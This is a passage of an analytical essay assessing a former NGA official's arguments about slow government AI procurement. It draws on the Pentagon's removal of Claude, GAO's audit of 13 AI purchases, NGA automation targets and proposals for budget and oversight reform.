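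Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

The Pentagon has had to remove Claude from its systems, a large-scale test of Vinci's point about decommissioning. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article relaying the BBC's reporting, says the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into so many systems. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, only about eight months after the designation, with an order from the top and several rival models available. Vinci's "years ahead" may be too pessimistic when a good substitute exists and nobody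 is allowed to keep the old tool.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. He told reporters in September that the department now wanted several models, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Using several protects the department if it loses one supplier, but not if all the leading companies set the same limit. Each replacement also needs its own testing, because two models can make different mistakes on the same intelligence. Michael also said that users liked the replacements better, but he is hardly neutral, since his department was in court with the company they replaced.

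In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) wants a bigger change. He objects that the Pentagon rents AI it doesn't control, and proposes models with open code or weights that the government can inspect, modify and run itself. No supplier could then withdraw the software or restrict its use. But the government would need far more AI engineers than the NGA managed to hire in Vinci's time, and it would have to keep its models from falling behind commercial ones.

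Agencies can also become dependent on a traditional contractor if they order a custom system that nobody else may be able to maintain. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, it could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the availability of these alternatives supports Vinci's preference for the open market. But the episode also gives young companies a reason to be wary of government work, which is bad for his plan. The former officials warned that the ruling "will threaten all defense contractors". A startup that earns most of its money from private customers might reasonably decide that a small government contract isn't worth the risk of a ban that drives some of those customers away.

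### Vinci's stake in the answer

Vinci heads Vico, so he would benefit if agencies followed his advice. Intelligence agencies are natural customers for its forecasting platform, though CNAS's *From Classified to Commercial* (2026) describes the platform without naming any customers.

That interest can't be the source of his argument, because he was already making it in 2017 and 2018 as a government official. He may have sympathized with startups before Vico, since he came to the NGA from one he had founded. But plenty of what he said then would not help a company sell to agencies. He told Wilson that the people doing things the old way are sometimes right, and he wanted agencies to put new products through a formal process before making them standard.

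Vinci's stake matters more for claims that rest mainly on his own judgment. The Pentagon's trouble with Claude is independent evidence for his claim that old tools are hard to remove. But his goal of having AI do 90 percent of intelligence work favors companies like his, and he hasn't offered test results to show that AI could do the work well enough, so that goal warrants more skepticism.

A seller's bias can also show up in what he leaves out. Vinci has said much more about the risks of buying too slowly than about the risks of overpaying or relying on the wrong supplier. His emphasis was the same when he oversaw the NGA's purchases, so self-interest may not be the cause. Agencies that take his advice still need someone else to warn them about price.

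## Do later events bear Vinci out?

### The 75 percent target

The NGA's target of automating 75 percent of its work is the clearest test of how fast the agency adopted AI, but its leaders stated the target in two ways. In the 2017 speech that Breaking Defense reproduced, Cardillo said analysts had more imagery than they could handle, and he wanted to automate "75% of their tasks" so they could work on the hardest problems. He gave no deadline. A year later Vinci told Pomerleau that the agency meant to automate 75 percent of "what we currently do within five years", or by spring 2023.

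The NGA could have met Cardillo's target and missed Vinci's, because analysts are only part of an agency that also makes nautical charts, helps keep GPS accurate and manages contracts. The share of tasks automated can also differ from the share of time saved. Suppose an analyst makes 15 quick checks of known sites in a week, at 20 minutes each, and carries out five investigations of seven hours each. Software that took over all the checks would automate 75 percent of the tasks but save only an eighth of the time. At the NGA the saving could have been much larger. Air University's *Artificial intelligence can free imagery analysts to focus more on the unknown* quotes Susan Kalweit, the agency's director of analysis, who said that watching familiar places left analysts less than ten percent of their time for the most important unknowns.

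The agency doesn't seem to have announced a result in 2023. The nearest figure comes from its deputy director, Markham (2026), in *National Security Space Programs*, his testimony to a House subcommittee that March. He said that tools for jobs such as change detection do "about 30 percent of basic analytic work". He was describing data-processing hubs near military commands and didn't mention the 75 percent target, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing. But if 30 percent is roughly right for the whole agency, the NGA was still well short of the target almost three years after Vinci's deadline.

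That would fit Vinci's complaint about slow adoption, but it could also mean that the target, which Vinci helped to promote, was unrealistic from the start.

Old data that machines couldn't read was a more basic cause of delay than bureaucracy or culture. In 2018 experienced NGA analysts spent six months trying to automate the agency's work from collection to reporting. Tara Bradburn, who led the automation initiative, called the state of the data a "wake-up call", according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Automation*. Analysts and data scientists had to do a lot of work to make the old data readable, and Bradburn said the agency couldn't keep that up on a larger scale.

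Vinci had compared the NGA to Saudi Arabia for its wealth of data. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, a speech he gave as the agency's director, said it held more than 290 petabytes in Amazon's cloud alone. Yet in September 2024 he had announced plans to spend over $700 million, probably across several years, on labeling images so that software could learn from them. Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country’s largest data-labeling effort* (2024) compares that with an estimated $800 million spent on labeling worldwide two years earlier. The agency had plenty of data but still had to pay to prepare it, an obstacle that hardly figures in Vinci's account.

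### How the NGA uses AI in 2026

AI is now part of routine work at the NGA. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that models do much of the image analysis, detecting objects and flagging anything unusual, while people interpret the findings. The NGA has also moved toward the commercial market, as Vinci prefers. SpaceNews' *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to open programs to more vendors* reports that the agency increasingly buys data and analysis from companies instead of building its own systems.

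The best-known tool is NGA Maven, which grew out of Project Maven. Markham testified that it had over 30,000 active users. The number of people using the NGA's AI tools had already quadrupled in about a year, according to ClearanceJobs' *VADM Whitworth on AI, China, Maven, and What's Next for NGA* (2025). Maven still has room to grow, since one of the agency's web services gives more than 400,000 people access to commercial images.

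The evidence of benefits is weaker. Markham said that military commands had cut the time they need to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 percent in some cases. That figure is a best case, not an average, and without error rates it is hard to know how many of the faster detections are correct. Whitworth also cited an 80 percent figure in Machi's *NGA Director Lauds Latency Improvement For Data Collection*, but he was comparing the speed of image processing with a year earlier.

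In October 2025 the NGA set up a Rapid Capabilities Office to bring in commercial technology. According to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026), the office's task is to cut purchasing times from years to weeks. Vinci wanted the same thing in 2018. Chris Parrett, who runs the office, said it would have to "take a lot of risk in acquisition" and wouldn't wait for a perfect solution. SpaceNews' *NGA Rapid Capabilities Office to embrace speed and risk-taking* (2026) reports that it will start with short pilots and use other transaction agreements.

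Parrett also sees the problem that Vinci called the valley of death. He wants agreements with the NGA's program managers so that successful tools "move into a program-management line". The Office of Ventures and Innovation had much the same job in 2017. That the agency needed another such office eight years later supports Vinci's diagnosis but is a bad sign for his remedy. Parrett's team has limited resources and hundreds of potential suppliers, so it could easily end up with more promising pilots than program managers are willing to adopt.

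The NGA's main check on the risk is accreditation, a standard evaluation of whether a model is reliable enough for intelligence work. The agency started a pilot in 2024, and by May 2026 it was inviting companies to submit their image-recognition models to a 90-day process. Accreditation could help a company compete for contracts. If better algorithms really appear every six weeks, two will come out while the agency is evaluating a single model. The scheme will save time only if an updated model doesn't have to go through the whole process again.

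Staff worries now extend beyond losing jobs. Sasha Muth said her "biggest fear" was that the NGA would lose a lot of expertise within five years, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA taking cautious approach to AI adoption in human resources* (2026). Muth was discussing personnel work, where people learn partly by doing the tasks that software is taking over. Image analysts could have the same problem, because someone who has never searched pictures by hand may be slow to notice what a program has missed.

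The agency's director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, has tried to reassure people by describing the goal as a combination of "human insight and machine speed" (*AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT*, Breaking Defense, 2026). Novelly reports in *Want to join NGA?* (2026) that the agency wants recruits with AI skills and is retraining its current workers. It is unclear how many employees still fear for their jobs.

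### The offices that hold the money

Other insiders have reached partly similar conclusions. Corin Stone, a longtime intelligence official, covered culture, budgets, purchasing, risk and oversight in the 2021 Just Security series *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community*.

Stone agrees with Vinci that culture matters but attributes the resistance to different staff. Vinci compared intelligence officers to sailors attached to their battleships. Stone thinks people who run operations are fairly comfortable with risk, because they can't do their jobs without it. Staff who handle budgets, contracts and hiring can avoid risk by sticking to standard procedure, and they could lose money, reputation or even their position if an experiment failed. An analyst may therefore want a tool that a contracting officer has little reason to buy.

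Stone is also much more specific than Vinci about money. Agencies must define their needs at the start of a three-year budget cycle, and most of the money expires at the end of the fiscal year. These rules suit a satellite, whose design shouldn't change much after the first year. An AI program keeps moving between research and daily use, so an office can have enough money in total but too little for the program's current stage. Stone's Just Security article on budgets proposes a single fund that covers all stages of software, and money that doesn't expire. Both changes would require action by Congress.

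But Stone concedes that agencies don't fully use the flexibility they have, because too few of their officers understand it. Agencies also judge purchasing staff far more by how much money they commit before the year ends than by whether the projects work. This helps Vinci's case, since it suggests that poor training and incentives slow agencies down even where the law lets them move faster.

The intelligence community's 18 members had no common method for weighing risk in 2021. In the Just Security article on risk, Stone proposes that officials first estimate how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. They would then lower that estimate to account for safeguards, such as isolating a program so that a compromise can't spread to other systems. Finally, they would compare the remaining risk with the risk of doing nothing. Vinci made a looser version of this argument when he pointed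 out that people make mistakes too.

Vinci barely mentions Congress in his account of the obstacles, though he needed its permission for the data-lending plan. Four committees oversee the intelligence community's programs and money, and they usually check progress against fixed costs, schedules and deliverables. By those measures, an official who drops a failing AI method halfway through can look like a bad manager, even if stopping was the right decision. Stone's last article for Just Security proposes that the committees adopt more flexible measures. In return, they would get regular briefings on important AI projects and a yearly review of any non-expiring funds, with the power to cut those funds off.

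Stone's series draws on experience and doesn't count how many projects each obstacle delayed, which is also the main weakness of Vinci's evidence.

### Pilots that don't spread

Four years later, two former Pentagon officials also saw impressive pilots that never spread. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) objected to the department's decision that August to move its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office from the senior leadership into the research department. They feared that the military would take the move as a sign that AI was still experimental, and that the office's work would get stuck in the ordinary budget process. Vinci wanted technology chiefs to report to the head of an agency for a similar reason. However, Plumb had run the office and so was hardly a neutral judge of its importance.

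Plumb and Horowitz's main success story is a program that gathers data from across the military so that commanders can act on it faster. The Pentagon has worked on it for several years. At one point the program was widely criticized, but 18 months later it had a basic working version, and six months after that it went into use around the world. They credit close cooperation among users, engineers and senior leaders, and the decision to change procedures together with the technology, which is very close to Vinci's advice. The turnaround came before the latest purchasing reforms, so the old rules didn't prevent it.

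### What auditors found in 13 purchases

The most systematic evidence is *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The auditors studied 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. They examined 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They picked the cases for variety, so the findings may not hold for other purchases. Only one case, NGA Maven, came from an intelligence agency.

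Officials at these four agencies and the Commerce Department described six common difficulties: finding technical experts, securing rights to data, buying quickly enough, defining what they needed, testing the products and predicting the cost. The five agencies agreed partly because the auditors began with problems that most of them had raised and then checked those problems with all five. The auditors didn't measure how much delay each difficulty caused.

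Two of the difficulties closely match Vinci's diagnosis. Leaders at Veterans Affairs said that a standard contract could take two years to award, and that at that pace agencies were no longer buying innovation. The shortage of data scientists and engineers also made it hard to compare companies' proposals. Munsell had similarly found that the NGA needed its own developers to explain what the agency wanted.

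Other findings fit his argument less well. Vinci has praised the speed of Project Maven, but NGA officials told the auditors that the Pentagon, to get new capabilities quickly, had funded it without well-defined requirements. As a result, the agency couldn't hold companies to the weekly deliveries it needed. It has been adding performance requirements to later contracts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a similar problem after it used an existing contract to get a disaster-planning tool on time. Under that contract, it couldn't require the company to keep testing the tool.

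Vinci has said little about data rights, and a working tool can be much less useful without them. FEMA bought software that assesses damage from aerial images, then found it couldn't share the results with other federal and state partners because it hadn't secured the rights at the outset. The NGA's Maven team held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting staff, and afterwards still wanted more training.

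Costs can be just as hard to foresee. The Army turned down a proposal for targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in license fees.

Agencies have retired three of the 13 systems. One of them searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, and officials dropped it before full production because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. It would count as a project lost in the valley of death, but stopping it was probably sensible. However, officials recorded no lessons from it, which was a waste because the department had several other AI projects for preventing suicide.

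The auditors made four recommendations to address that problem, asking the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the GSA to collect lessons from every AI purchase, including useful contract clauses, and share them through a common repository. All four agencies agreed. The remedy is modest and rather bureaucratic, much like the standard process Vinci wanted to build at the NGA.

### New rules, few results

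The CIA announced an overhaul of its purchasing in February 2026 to get new technology into use faster. That September, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) still described the CIA and other agencies as making changes to support rapid adoption. It is unclear whether companies now get their products to CIA officers any sooner. A faster contract doesn't shorten the wait for a budget line, so a tool that the CIA first tried in spring 2026 would ordinarily not get one before October 2027.

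In April 2025 the president ordered a broader change, a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation to remove most rules that no law requires. In December the Pentagon began to adapt its own supplement to the regulation. When GAO reported in April 2026, agencies were already using much of the new text, but the formal rulemaking wasn't finished. GAO thought it was too soon to tell which ways of buying AI would work best.

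The Pentagon's AI contracts are a poor measure of adoption. In July 2025 it signed other transaction agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, though actual spending may be far lower. On May 1, 2026, it announced deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to put AI on classified networks, according to SpaceNews. Once the systems are available, officials still need training and a reason to use them.

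That same month, Bredenkamp promised a plan for the NGA to become an "AI first organization". She said the plan would cover purchasing, governance and business operations as well as intelligence, according to Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce*.

### Were the obstacles real?

The dates don't fit well with the idea that these reforms enabled the growth in AI use. Use of the NGA's tools had quadrupled by May 2025, only a month after the president ordered the rewrite and five months before the Rapid Capabilities Office existed. Federal agencies as a whole more than doubled their reported use of AI between 2023 and 2024, also under the old rules.

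The obstacles may therefore have been weaker than Vinci claimed, at least for projects with powerful supporters. The deputy secretary of defense backed Maven, and the data program that Plumb and Horowitz describe had the attention of senior leaders. The Pentagon removed Claude within about eight months because the defense secretary ordered it. But senior officials can only push a few projects at a time. A small team with a useful program but no senior backer needs the same approvals, and Vinci was complaining mainly about ordinary projects like this.

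Even Maven took years to spread. The Pentagon started it in 2017, and it had become a formal program by 2024, according to Defense One. Some of the recent growth may be a delayed result of becoming a formal program, since regular funding makes it easier to support thousands of users. Such growth would be expected if Vinci is right to emphasize turning trials into standard programs.

Better technology probably explains much of the rest. Many of today's general-purpose models can do useful work without the large labeled datasets that programs needed in 2018, and agencies can buy them ready-made. Officials are more willing to accept a slow purchase when the product is clearly worth having, so AI use could keep growing quickly even if the procedures have hardly sped up since Vinci complained about them.
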